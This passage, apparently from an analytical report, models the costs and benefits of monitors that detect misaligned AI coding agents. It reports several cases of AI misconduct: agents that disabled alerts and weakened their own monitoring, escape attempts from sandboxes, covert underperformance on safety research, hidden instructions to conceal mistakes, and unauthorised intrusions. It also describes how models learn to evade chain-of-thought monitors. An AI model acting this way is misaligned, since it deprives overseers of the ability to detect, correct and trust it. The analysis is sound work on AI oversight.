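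Making that request compulsory would mostly raise the chance of disclosure. With chances of 50, 70 and 50 percent, the monitor that blocks nothing breaks even at 7.9 percent. Raising only the chance of disclosure, to 90 percent, lowers the break-even to 6.1 percent. The rest of the drop, to 3.6 percent, depends on whether others believe the report and act on it. At the September hearing, Chris Painter, METR's president, asked for more public information about both incidents and how well safeguards work. A report that included both would let a rival judge whether its own monitors would have caught the same attempt.

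## Counting the costs that detection brings

The break-even formula charges detection for two things, the cost of running the monitor and the cost of responding to false alarms. Detection has other costs too, and some of them could leave people worse off than if they had no monitor. The table shows where each cost enters the calculation and how an assessor might notice it. (Unsourced figures in this section are invented for illustration.)

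| Cost | Change in the calculation | Sign in practice |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Investigating alarms | C rises, and G falls if the work causes delay | A growing backlog of alarms |
| Needless pauses | f·r·K rises | Work stops and resumes with nothing changed |
| False reassurance | L rises once the monitor is in place | The model gets wider access because its logs are clean |
| Legal and reputational exposure | The developer lowers d or discloses less | Few searches of old records |
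| Rivals' reactions | G falls | A rival hurries a release after hearing of a setback |
| Training on what the monitor flags | d falls | Alarms fall much faster than misbehaviour does |
| Less cooperative models | C may rise | Worse work when the model has notice of monitoring |

### Investigating alarms

An alarm costs money even if it leads to no action, because someone has to find out what happened. In September 2026, Axios reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents of problematic behaviour by models (Mills, 2026, *Scoop*). Many of these may need no action. Some came from tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, some were failed attempts, and most had caused no known harm.

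The number of incidents is so large partly because developers run hundreds of thousands of tests. In adversarial tests that Claude Opus 5.5 could not solve without leaving its isolated environment, it tried to leave in 1.5 percent of runs. At that rate, 200,000 runs would produce 3,000 incidents.

If clearing an incident takes half an hour, 30,000 of them would keep about eight people busy for a year. The outside investigation of the July attack took three people six days. Giving every incident that much attention would keep more than 2,000 people busy for a year. The actual workload is probably much closer to the lower figure, since few incidents are as serious as the July attack.

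Most of this work is done on models that turn out to be well behaved, so the simplest approach is to add it to C. Adding half a unit to C would raise the break-even in the running example from 0.95 to 1.4 percent. Computing costs also belong in C. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) gives OpenAI's estimate that monitoring adds about 20 percent to the computing needed to run the models it covers.

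Slow investigations also reduce G. Sam Altman admitted in September that OpenAI's review had been slower than the company wanted. He said it was working through "petabytes of agent activity logs", according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic Investigate Tens Of Thousands Of AI Incidents*.

The usual remedy is to review alarms in stages. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* describes a system that tolerates some false alarms from lightweight classifiers scanning a model's internal activity. An AI reviewer reads what they flag, and an investigating agent examines whatever still looks suspicious. For sensitive work, a further check compares the agent's records with network logs before a person is alerted.

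Each stage saves labour but can discard a real incident. If three stages each keep 90 percent of real incidents, only 73 percent reach a person, and a detection rate of 0.4 falls to 0.29. OpenAI guards against this by also passing on a random 5 percent of the activity that the classifiers clear. If the classifiers had missed 200 incidents, about ten would be in the sample. If the later stages recognised those ten, OpenAI could estimate how many incidents the classifiers miss, but the other 190 would remain undetected.

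### Needless pauses

OpenAI's rule is to pause unless staff can quickly show that an alert is false, which increases the false-alarm term in the formula. If the monitor in the running example eventually flags a fifth of well-behaved models, the break-even rises to 2.8 percent, worse than the 2 percent for blocking alone.

A staged response can recover most of this loss. Suppose the company first pauses briefly, losing 1 unit, and investigates before making the full response, which loses 20. If the investigation clears 95 percent of false alarms and confirms 90 percent of true ones, the break-even falls to 1.2 percent. OpenAI's current system partly works this way, since some critical alerts automatically pause the affected work while the investigation continues.

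Staging works only if the brief pause stops the harm and costs little. Leaving thousands of machines idle is expensive, even for an hour. K also includes ground lost to competitors. OpenAI says that pausing its most capable models hurt its competitive position, and that it decided to pause without knowing whether other developers applied comparable standards.

However, not every delay belongs in K. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) acknowledges that its new safety requirements slow the release of models. A requirement that applies to every model costs the same whether or not an alarm goes off, so its cost belongs in C.

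### Clean logs and riskier use

A company that trusts its monitor may give its model more access. In the running example, a misaligned model does 100 units of harm without a monitor and 50 with one. If the company doubles the model's exposure because it has a monitor, the harm returns to 100, which cancels the benefit of blocking. The break-even is then 1.8 percent, because detection is the monitor's only remaining benefit. If exposure triples, the harm rises to 150 and the break-even to about 17 percent. These figures leave out whatever the company gains from wider use.

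A rational company with an accurate view of its monitor would expand its use of AI only if the gain exceeded the added risk, so wider use isn't necessarily a mistake. False reassurance arises only if the company is wrong about the monitor or the losses fall on someone else.

Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2023), in *Safeguarding the safeguards*, discuss both problems for alignment work, which they take to include safety testing. People deciding whether to release a model may believe it is more aligned than it is. They may also assume that a method that works on current models will work on more capable ones. Some developers might do safety work mainly for appearances, which makes it even harder for outsiders to form accurate beliefs.

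The "dangerous valley" can arise even when nobody holds a mistaken belief. Suppose releasing a model would earn a company 5 units and benefit nobody else. The model has a 5 percent chance of being misaligned, in which case it would do 600 units of harm, so the expected harm is 30. If the company bears a fifth of that, or 6 units, it won't release the model. A monitor that prevents half the harm reduces the company's share to 3, so the company releases it. Society gains 5 units and loses an expected 15, so it would have been better off without the monitor.

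To counter false reassurance, Guest and colleagues recommend external audits and keeping the ability to restrict or withdraw a model after release. An audit corrects a wrong belief but doesn't address losses that fall on others. For the valley, Guest and colleagues suggest licensing, so that a regulator can block a release that is worthwhile only for the developer.

Audits can find serious gaps in monitoring, but they soon go out of date when the system changes every month. When METR and Redwood Research examined OpenAI's monitoring in July and August 2026, they found a vulnerability that could have hidden hundreds of agent actions, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*. But they assessed the system as it stood on 21 July, and OpenAI was already expanding it. OpenAI has also acknowledged that its misalignment monitors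 were not active in the evaluations where the July attack began, so a lack of alerts would have been no evidence about those agents.

### Reasons not to look

A record of misbehaviour can be used against the company that keeps it, as California's suit against OpenAI shows. Suppose the company bears a fifth of all losses, so that its own L is 20 and its G is 60, and each true catch brings legal and reputational costs of 50. If the model is misaligned, blocking is worth 10 units to the company and responding to alarms is worth 8, but the expected legal and reputational costs are 20. The monitor therefore makes the company worse off at any credence in misalignment. A firewall that blocked just as much but kept no record would break even at a credence of 10 percent, so a company that cared only about its own losses would choose the firewall.

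A regulator should not subtract all of this exposure from the monitor's value, because fines and damages are a cost to the company but a gain to whoever receives them. But society loses the evidence if the company decides not to collect it or keeps it private.

Concern about reputation can discourage disclosure. thezvi notes in *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems* that OpenAI kept its report on a misbehaving internal model off its official account because it worried the report would look like self-promotional hype. Outside reviewers face restrictions too. METR and Redwood Research gave OpenAI a 61-page report but had agreed to publish only a broad summary, and they could not independently disclose what OpenAI had removed from it.

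The terms for the later Apollo assessment are better, but Apollo still can't easily publish what employees tell its assessors. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo can publish such information only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can say so.

Despite these pressures, Anthropic searched its old evaluation records and published the breaches it found. But nobody outside the companies can know how many such searches they decided not to make.

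Regulators could reduce the penalty for finding incidents by promising not to punish developers for those they report promptly and honestly. American aviation has a version of this. Pilots who report an unintentional violation to a system run by NASA can avoid a penalty, though the protection excludes accidents and crimes. A scheme for AI developers would need similar exclusions, or developers could gain immunity for a reckless decision by reporting it. The regulator's promise also wouldn't stop victims from suing or newspapers from writing about the incident.

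Common definitions would help limit the damage that reporting incidents does to a developer's reputation. OpenAI has proposed international standards with shared severity levels and reporting thresholds, as NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Urges US To Lead Global Safety Standards For Frontier AI* reports. These standards would work best if developers also published how much they had examined. Otherwise, a developer that checks all its runs and finds 300 incidents looks ten times worse than one that has the same number of runs but checks a tenth of them and finds 30.

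### When other people react to the evidence

I. J. Good's theorem, that free evidence can't have negative value, applies to one rational person choosing alone. In 1971, the economist Jack Hirshleifer showed that public information can leave everyone worse off by destroying arrangements they would all have wanted.

Insurance is the standard example of how detection can impose a cost. Suppose two companies know that one of them will suffer a breach costing 100 units, and each is equally likely to be the victim. Both would sign a contract to split the loss, because they prefer losing 50 for certain to an even chance of losing 0 or 100. If a public test identifies the victim before they sign, the other company has no reason to share the loss. Unless the test also helps somebody prevent the breach, it leaves the total loss unchanged and makes the insurance impossible. Beforehand, both companies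 would have preferred that nobody run the test, even though neither makes a mistake in responding to the result.

Restraint among AI developers could fail in the same way. Companies that don't know who will be ahead next year may all accept a limit on development. Once they learn that one of them has fallen behind, the others may prefer to keep their lead.

News of a setback could also speed up a race with no agreement in place. Suppose a developer gains 100 units from coming first and loses 15 by rushing. While its rival is working normally, rushing would raise its chance of coming first from 10 to 20 percent. That is an expected gain of only 10 units, so it wouldn't rush. After the rival announces a long pause, rushing would raise the chance from 30 to 55 percent, an expected gain of 25 units, so it would rush. If the rushed model does 40 units of expected harm to other people, the announcement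 has caused that harm. With the short pause from earlier (G = 60 and K = 20), this would cancel the whole net benefit of responding to the alarm.

None of the incidents of 2026 is a clear example of such a race. When OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, thezvi argued in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* that this left Anthropic in a strong enough position to hold back its own largest models. Anthropic did later delay the initial training of new frontier models by six weeks, but it said the decision had nothing to do with security incidents. The delay is therefore poor evidence that one developer's setback encourages another's restraint.

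When a company announces a pause, it is safer to also publish what its model did, because rivals may then be convinced that their own models have the same fault. If they hear only about the pause, they will see a chance to get ahead. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, have proposed common safety standards so that careful companies don't fall behind careless ones. Their proposal leaves open how anyone would enforce the standards, and without enforcement a company that expects to win has little reason to comply.

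### Training against the detector

A detector relies on signs that usually accompany misbehaviour, such as a written intention to cheat. If a developer penalises a model whenever the detector raises an alarm, training favours any change that leads to fewer alarms. The reward is the same whether the model stops misbehaving or continues without showing the signs.

Suppose a model cheats on 100 of 1,000 tasks and the detector flags 80 of them. After training on the flags, the model cheats on 30 tasks and the detector flags 3. Training has removed 70 percent of the cheating, but the detection rate has fallen from 80 to 10 percent. A company that still assumed 80 percent would conclude that about 4 tasks involved cheating.

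In a 2025 OpenAI experiment, a penalised model stopped writing about cheating but kept cheating. The company's September 2026 guidelines recommend that automated graders not see a model's step-by-step reasoning, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. Under a related rule, when a monitor flags a training sample for misalignment, OpenAI leaves the reward unchanged and keeps the sample in training, so that the model gains nothing by hiding its misconduct.

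That protects the detector, but training may continue to reward the misconduct. The guidelines are meant to limit this by repairing flawed tasks and adjusting graders to penalise attempts to exploit them. More generally, a developer can use one detector in training and reserve another, based on different signs, for audits. The training detector may lose its value over time, but the audit detector should remain informative as long as its results never affect the rewards.

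Keeping monitoring separate from training is difficult in practice. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes failures to do this with the chain of thought (CoT), a model's written reasoning. OpenAI found that it had made the same mistake with some released models, though its tests showed no clear damage to monitoring.

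Separation may not be enough even when it works, because *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) finds that flawed rewards can also make reasoning less informative. People can also undo the separation without changing a reward. If a company trains ten candidate models and releases the one with the fewest audit alarms, it may have selected the model that the audit detector is worst at catching. OpenAI has raised a similar concern about turning misbehaviour caught in deployed models into new tests, which may keep selecting for models that misbehave only when they correctly believe nobody is monitoring them.

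Developers therefore need to keep measuring d. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) proposes that they publish an indicator for each of five conditions that chain-of-thought monitoring depends on. If several indicators deteriorate together, the earliest broken condition in the sequence shows where monitoring first failed.

Old measurements can mislead badly. In March 2026, The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning* reported a study in which most models followed instructions about how to write their reasoning in less than 10 percent of cases. By September, GPT-6 Astra did so in 60.9 percent of cases for reasoning of moderate length, against 16.1 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’*. In November, OpenAI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra was better than GPT-6 Astra at evading monitors that read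 its reasoning in some tests. thezvi concluded that such monitoring has, or soon will have, little value where it matters most, though for now a monitor that reads both reasoning and actions could still catch particular attempts at sabotage or escape. These results are a reason to lower d for any monitor that relies on written reasoning, though they don't show that training against detectors caused the change.

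### Whether monitoring makes models less cooperative

Employees who resent surveillance may do less for their employer. A model might also do worse work when it is told it is being monitored, perhaps because it has learned to associate such notices with caution. The company would bear this loss whether or not the model was misaligned, so the loss belongs in C.

There is little direct evidence on whether monitoring makes models less useful. When researchers told GPT-6 Astra that a monitor was reading its reasoning, the model sometimes wrote out much less of that reasoning. In the March study, telling models they were monitored raised their control over their reasoning by up to four percentage points. Both results are relevant to what a monitor can read, and therefore to d, but neither is a measure of usefulness.

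thezvi reports in *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks* that OpenAI gave Astra matched coding tasks, described either as safety research or as capabilities work. Astra met about 10 percent of the hidden marking criteria under the safety description and about 16 percent under the capabilities description. Adding an instruction to be careful widened the gap by half. An OpenAI researcher said the company had no evidence that the underperformance was strategic, and suggested that the model found the tasks dubious but didn't want to refuse openly. The experiment didn't vary the monitoring, so it shows only that context can lower the quality of a model's work without an open refusal.

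Ghaffary (2026), in *Agents turned off alerts, weakened system that flags AI misbehavior*, reports that OpenAI had no satisfying explanation for why the agents weakened their own monitoring, and was still assessing whether its models have a wider tendency to avoid monitoring. The agents' behaviour is therefore not clearly better evidence.

For now, an assessor could try a range of values that starts at zero. If the model's work is worth 50 units and monitoring makes it 1 percent worse, C rises by half a unit, as much as in the investigation example. A company could measure the effect by comparing a model's results on the same tasks with and without notice of monitoring. If the model assumes it is being watched in both cases, the comparison will understate the effect. The company would also have to repeat the test for each new model, since the underperformance on safety research did not appear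 in GPT-5.6 Sol.

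## A full estimate, tested by changing its assumptions

Suppose a developer runs many copies of an AI model as coding agents on its own systems, where they write and test software, including software for training the next model. The developer is considering a monitor that would block some of the agents' actions and page an engineer about suspicious ones. The estimate covers one year and uses the base-case values from the running example, with one unit equal to a million dollars. (Unsourced figures in this section are invented for illustration.)

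| Input | Base value | Where a real estimate would come from | How uncertain it is |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Safeguard cost, C | 1 | Computing bills and staff time | Within about 50 percent |
| Loss, L | 100 | A list of possible harms, with a probability and a cost for each | A factor of 10 or more either way |
| Blocking rate, b | 0.5 | Staged attempts, weighted by the harm each would do | Perhaps 0.2 to 0.8 |
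| Detection rate, d | 0.4 | Staged attempts, minus what others would catch | Perhaps 0.1 to 0.6 |
| False-alarm rate, f | 0.001 | Alarms about work that staff have checked | A factor of 100 |
| Response probability, r | 0.5 | Drills and past responses | Perhaps 0.1 to 0.9 |
| Response benefit, G | 300 | A forecast of what the response would change | A factor of 10 or more either way |
| Response cost, K | 20 | The value of work lost during a pause | A factor of 2 or 3 |

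### Filling in the inputs

The monitor's cost is the easiest input to estimate. OpenAI's figure of about 20 percent extra computing is a reasonable start. If the agents use 3 units of computing a year, monitoring them adds 0.6, and engineers to handle the alarms might add the equivalent of another 0.4.

To estimate L, the developer has to list what a misaligned model might do in a year without the monitor. Suppose the model has a 50 percent chance of sabotaging code (a loss of 20 units), a 10 percent chance of attacking another organisation (a loss of 200) and a 1 percent chance of escaping (a loss of 7,000). The expected losses are 10, 20 and 70 units, so L is 100. Most of that comes from escape, the outcome the developer understands least. If the chance of escape were 0.1 percent, L would be 37, and if it were 10 percent, L would be 730.

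The blocking rate b is the share of this loss that the monitor prevents, not the share of attempts it stops. A monitor that stopped 90 percent of sabotage and attacks but only a third of escapes would prevent about half the loss. But if most of the staged attempts were sabotage, simply counting the attempts it stopped would give an estimate of b close to 0.9.

Staged attempts can also help an assessor estimate d and r, but only once there are results. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one developer's plans for such tests. Testers would train an adversarial agent, or pretend to be one, and check that monitors detect a high share of its harmful behaviour. The developer would also study whether relevant experts understand the monitor's flags and act on them before significant harm occurs. The evaluation commends these tests but notes that the developer lists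 them only as possibilities and describes them in general terms.

Published incident rates are a poor substitute for estimates of d and f. Mediafax's *OpenAI dezvăluie șase noi incidente de siguranță AI care au ridicat riscuri* reports that OpenAI examined the summaries its models write of their own work during training and detected instructions to hide mistakes or misaligned behaviour in 2.15 percent of the monitored summaries for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.27 percent for GPT-6 Astra. These rates leave out whatever the monitor missed, and they are per summary, while d and f are chances per model.

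The record of 2026 supports an r of about 0.5 for a short pause, but not for a lasting halt. The estimate of 300 for G therefore depends on the pause leading to lasting changes in training. Of the 300 units, 60 might come from this model's later use and 240 from related models. G has to exclude harm done before anyone notices the problem, which can take a while. Mediafax reports that OpenAI discovered an 18 July incident on 9 August, and another incident ten days after it happened.

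K is mostly lost work. If the agents' work is worth 10 units a week, a two-week pause loses 20 units. thezvi quotes an OpenAI employee who said that taking a misaligned internal model offline had reduced the company's acceleration.

If the model is misaligned, blocking is worth 50 units and detection is worth 56 with these inputs. The break-even is still 0.95 percent, compared with 2 percent for blocking alone.

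A developer who thinks there is a 5 percent chance of misalignment would gain about 4.3 units a year from the monitor, while one who thinks the chance is 0.5 percent would lose about half a unit. The formula applies only up to the action threshold of 6.7 percent.

### Putting a price on catastrophe

The invented cost of an escape, 7,000 units, is $7 billion, which might cover the damage from a serious cyberattack but not large numbers of deaths. Economists have a standard way to compare deaths with spending, and the Stanford economist Charles Jones has applied it to AI.

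Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, starts from the value of about $10 million that US agencies place on a life when setting safety policy. At that value, avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's GDP per person. He compares this with the Covid-19 pandemic, when the United States gave up nearly 4 percent of GDP in response to a mortality risk of about 0.3 percent.

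The same value can be used for L. If a misaligned coding agent had a one-in-a-million chance of causing a million deaths, that would be one expected death, or 10 units. A chance of one in 100,000 would add 100 units and double L. A developer could not determine by testing which of these chances is closer to the truth.

On the cost side, Jones asks how much society should spend on reducing the risk, not whether a particular safeguard is worth its price. At the best level of spending, a simple relation holds:

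s/(1−s) = effectiveness × risk × value of life

Here s is the share of income spent on reducing the risk. Effectiveness is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1 percent. The value of life is measured in years of consumption, and $10 million is about 180 years of an average American's consumption. With an effectiveness of 0.01 and a risk of 1 percent, the right side is 0.01 × 0.01 × 180, or 0.018, so society should spend about 1.8 percent of its income.

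His full model gives much larger amounts. In the baseline, the risk of extinction is 1 percent over ten years, spending can remove at most half of it, and spending a year's GDP would remove half of that removable part. The best level of spending is then 15.8 percent of GDP a year. It falls to 8.3 percent if the risk is half as large, and to 5.9 percent if spending can remove only a fifth of the risk. These figures exclude the value of future generations. Counting as many future people as are alive today raises the best level of spending in the baseline to 29.5 percent.

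Jones also ran 10 million simulations in which the main inputs varied together. The best amount to spend averaged 8.1 percent of GDP, but it was zero in about a third of the simulations, because the risk was very low or spending did little to reduce it. Gilson (2026) reports in an article for Stanford's business school that Jones can't say exactly how much the United States should spend, but thinks it should be at least 1 percent of GDP, or more than $310 billion a year.

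Growiec and Prettner reach a higher minimum in *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025). Even with risk estimates at the bottom of AI experts' range, they find that society should be willing to give up at least 10 percent of consumption each year. But that figure is for eliminating the risk completely, whereas Jones allows for spending that only partly works. No monitor can eliminate the risk completely, so Jones's approach is closer to what a developer needs.

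An assessor who borrows Jones's 1 percent risk has to convert it before using it in L, because it is the overall chance of extinction, while L is the expected loss if the model is misaligned. If all the risk came from misalignment and the credence in misalignment, p, were 10 percent, the chance of extinction given misalignment would be 10 percent. Putting 1 percent into L and then multiplying by p would understate the expected loss tenfold. Jones's risk also covers all AI rather than one developer's model, and it includes people using AI to build weapons, which a monitor on internal coding agents would do little to prevent.

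His model is also prevention-only, because spending has no benefit except to reduce the risk directly. But even if the nation should spend $310 billion on safety, that doesn't justify every safeguard. A monitor that neither blocks nor detects anything would still be a waste of money.

### Changing one input at a time

Each row below changes one input and keeps the others at their base values. The middle column gives the top and bottom of the break-even fraction.

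| Change | Calculation | Break-even probability |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None (base case) | 1.01 / 106.01 | 0.95% |
| Nobody responds to alarms (r = 0) | 1 / 50 | 2.00% |
| Someone always responds (r = 1) | 1.02 / 162.02 | 0.63% |
| The monitor catches fewer misaligned models (d = 0.1) | 1.01 / 64.01 | 1.58% |
| More false alarms (f = 0.05) | 1.5 / 106.5 | 1.41% |
| Many more false alarms, with no attempt to screen them out (f = 0.2) | 3 / 108 | 2.78% |
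| The company counts only its own share of the later benefit (G = 60) | 1.01 / 58.01 | 1.74% |
| The monitor blocks nothing (b = 0) | 1.01 / 56.01 | 1.80% |

Only a false-alarm rate of 20 percent makes the developer worse off than if it had ignored detection. r is 0.5 throughout the table, so staff respond to half the alarms, true or false. If they responded to every alarm, the break-even would be even higher, at 3.01 percent.

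The row with a G of 60 understates how differently a company might see the decision. A company that bears only a fifth of the later losses probably bears only a fifth of the immediate ones too. Reducing L to 20 as well gives a break-even of 5.6 percent.

Changing one input at a time can also make an estimate look more robust than it is. Detection is worth d·r·(G−K), so errors in d and r multiply. If both are half their base values, detection is worth a quarter as much, and the break-even is 1.57 percent, almost the same as if d alone fell to 0.1.

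### How many false alarms are too many

Once the false-alarm rate reaches about 11 percent, responding to every alarm no longer lowers the break-even. In the earlier example, 20 of 1,000 models are misaligned, which is the prevention-only break-even of 2 percent, and the monitor catches 8 of them. Responding to those 8 gains 8 × 280, or 2,240 units. Each response to a false alarm loses 20 units, so 112 false alarms cancel the gain. That is 11.4 percent of the 980 well-behaved models.

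In symbols, with p₀ as the prevention-only break-even, the limit is

f = d × [(G−K)/K] × [p₀/(1−p₀)]

The response probability again cancels out, but the limit depends heavily on K, the cost of a response. If K were 60 instead of 20, the 8 true alarms would gain 1,920 units, 32 false alarms would be enough to cancel that gain, and the limit would fall to 3.3 percent.

A developer may find it hard to show that f is below the limit, because it has so few models. If the monitor has never raised a false alarm about 12 well-behaved models, f could still be as high as 22 percent at 95 percent confidence. Ruling out an f of 11.4 percent would take about 25 such models with no false alarms. The developer therefore has to estimate f from individual work sessions, or investigate alarms before committing to an expensive response.

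### A shortcut when false alarms are rare

When false alarms are rare enough to ignore, detection halves the break-even if d·r·(G−K) equals b·L. Without false alarms, the break-even is

C / (b·L + d·r·(G−K))

If R is the detection term divided by b·L, counting detection divides the break-even of C/(b·L) by 1 + R. When the two terms in the denominator are equal, R is 1 and the break-even halves. An R of 0.25 lowers it by a fifth, while cutting it to a tenth would take an R of 9.

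In the base case, R is 56/50, or 1.12, so the shortcut gives 2 percent divided by 2.12, or 0.94 percent. The full formula gives 0.95 percent. The two are close because false alarms, which the shortcut ignores, add only 0.01 to a cost of 1. At a false-alarm rate of 5 percent, they add 0.5, and the correct answer rises to 1.41 percent while the shortcut still gives 0.94 percent.

Detection makes the most difference to safeguards that block little. If this monitor prevented only 20 percent of the loss, R would be 2.8, and the break-even would fall from 5 percent to 1.3 percent.

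A reviewer can use the shortcut to test a bold claim. For example, a developer might say that detection cuts a monitor's break-even to a tenth. If the monitor blocks 50 units of harm, detection must be worth another 450 for the claim to be true. With d and r at their base values, G would have to be about 2,270 units. The reviewer can then ask what response would avert that much harm.

### A reviewer's checklist

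Each correction below starts from the base case, with its break-even of 0.95 percent.

| Error | Symptom | Correction | Corrected break-even |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Counting the same averted harm in L and G | The two lists of harms cover the same months | Remove the 100 units of G that L already includes | 1.17% |
| Crediting catches others would have made | d equals the monitor's score in staged tests | If others would make 15 of every 40 catches, use a d of 0.25 | 1.19% |
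| Assuming a response no one has promised | The estimate doesn't name anyone with the power to stop the agents | Lower r from 0.5 to 0.1 | 1.64% |
| Holding d fixed for more capable models | The tests used an older model | Halve d for the next model, and again for the one after | 1.29%, then 1.58% |
| Reporting one number when inputs span orders of magnitude | A precise break-even with no range | Let L run from 10 to 1,000, with G always three times L | 0.09% to 14% |

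The errors in the first four rows all make detection look better than it is. Correcting them together, with d halved once, gives a break-even of 1.92 percent. These errors could therefore account for nearly all of the improvement from 2 percent to 0.95 percent.

To find out what others would have caught, a reviewer needs the date of the developer's first internal alert, because public statements can mislead in either direction. According to CNA's *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehavior, warns safety challenges remain*, OpenAI acknowledged some incidents only after third parties had reported them, including an intrusion into RubyGems, a repository of software packages. Its monitors may have missed those incidents, but in another case, in which OpenAI's agents took over a dormant German wiki, company officials already knew and had chosen not to disclose it. OpenAI said the episode wasn't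 a security incident and resembled behaviour it had already reported.

There is reason to expect d to change with new models. Ghaffary reports that the OpenAI agents that weakened their own monitoring did so during two internal coding tasks, the same kind of work as in this example. OpenAI says that models able to work alone for long periods have more opportunities to take unwanted actions, and may do so in ways that tests designed for shorter tasks miss. More opportunities could raise d if each attempt is as easy to catch as before, but new kinds of attempts could lower it.

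Detected misbehaviour can fall because a model behaves better or because the monitor misses more of it. The share of OpenAI's summaries found to contain instructions to hide something fell about eightfold between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra. The newer model may well behave better. But if the monitor caught 80 percent of such summaries from the older model and only 10 percent from the newer one, the true share would be about 2.7 percent for both. The two published percentages are consistent with either explanation, so the developer would have to repeat its staged tests on the new model to tell which is right.

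### When to give a range or a ranking

A single break-even is defensible when the developer has measured the inputs that matter and the rest make little difference. That might be true of a cheap monitor that mainly blocks small, common harms, but it isn't true when most of L and G comes from an unlikely catastrophe.

Reporting a range is more honest in that case, and it may still be enough for a decision. If plausible inputs give break-evens from 0.6 to 2.8 percent, a developer whose credence is 5 percent should install the monitor whichever input is wrong. A developer whose credence is 1 percent can't yet tell whether to install it, and should find out which input moves the break-even across 1 percent and focus on measuring it.

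The inputs at each end of a range must be consistent with each other. The same catastrophe may account for most of both L and G, in which case the two should rise and fall together. This is why the last row of the checklist has such a wide range. If L ranged from 10 to 1,000 while G stayed at 300, the break-even would vary only from 1.7 to 0.18 percent.

A developer that wants to minimise its expected losses should average the possible losses before calculating the break-even, rather than average the break-evens. Suppose L is equally likely to be 10 or 1,000, with G always three times as large. The average L is 505 and the average G is 1,515, which gives a break-even of 0.18 percent. Averaging the two separate break-evens, 14.4 and 0.09 percent, would give 7.2 percent. Almost all of the monitor's expected value comes from the case in which L is 1,000, so a reader who finds that case far-fetched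 should also reject the 0.18 percent figure.

Jones's results show that even a sensible central estimate can be far from the average. He centred most of his ranges on the baseline values, but the baseline estimate was 15.8 percent of GDP, while the simulations averaged 8.1 percent. His simulations are a good model for assessors because he reports how often the answer is zero as well as the average.

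A ranking works best when a developer has a fixed budget and is choosing between safeguards that depend on the same uncertain inputs. Suppose two monitors cost the same and are alike except that monitor A blocks 50 percent of the loss and has a detection rate of 0.1, while monitor B blocks 40 percent and has a detection rate of 0.4.

| L, with G three times as large | Break-even for A | Break-even for B |
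| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 18.3% | 16.8% |
| 100 | 1.58% | 1.05% |
| 1,000 | 0.16% | 0.10% |

Nobody could responsibly give a single break-even for either monitor, but B is better in every row. To decide whether B is worth buying at all, the developer still needs a view on L and on its own credence. The ranking also depends on r, because A is better if nobody responds to alarms. With L at 100, B is better as long as r is above about 12 percent, so the developer can choose between them without an exact value for r. A few unannounced drills would probably show whether r is above that threshold.
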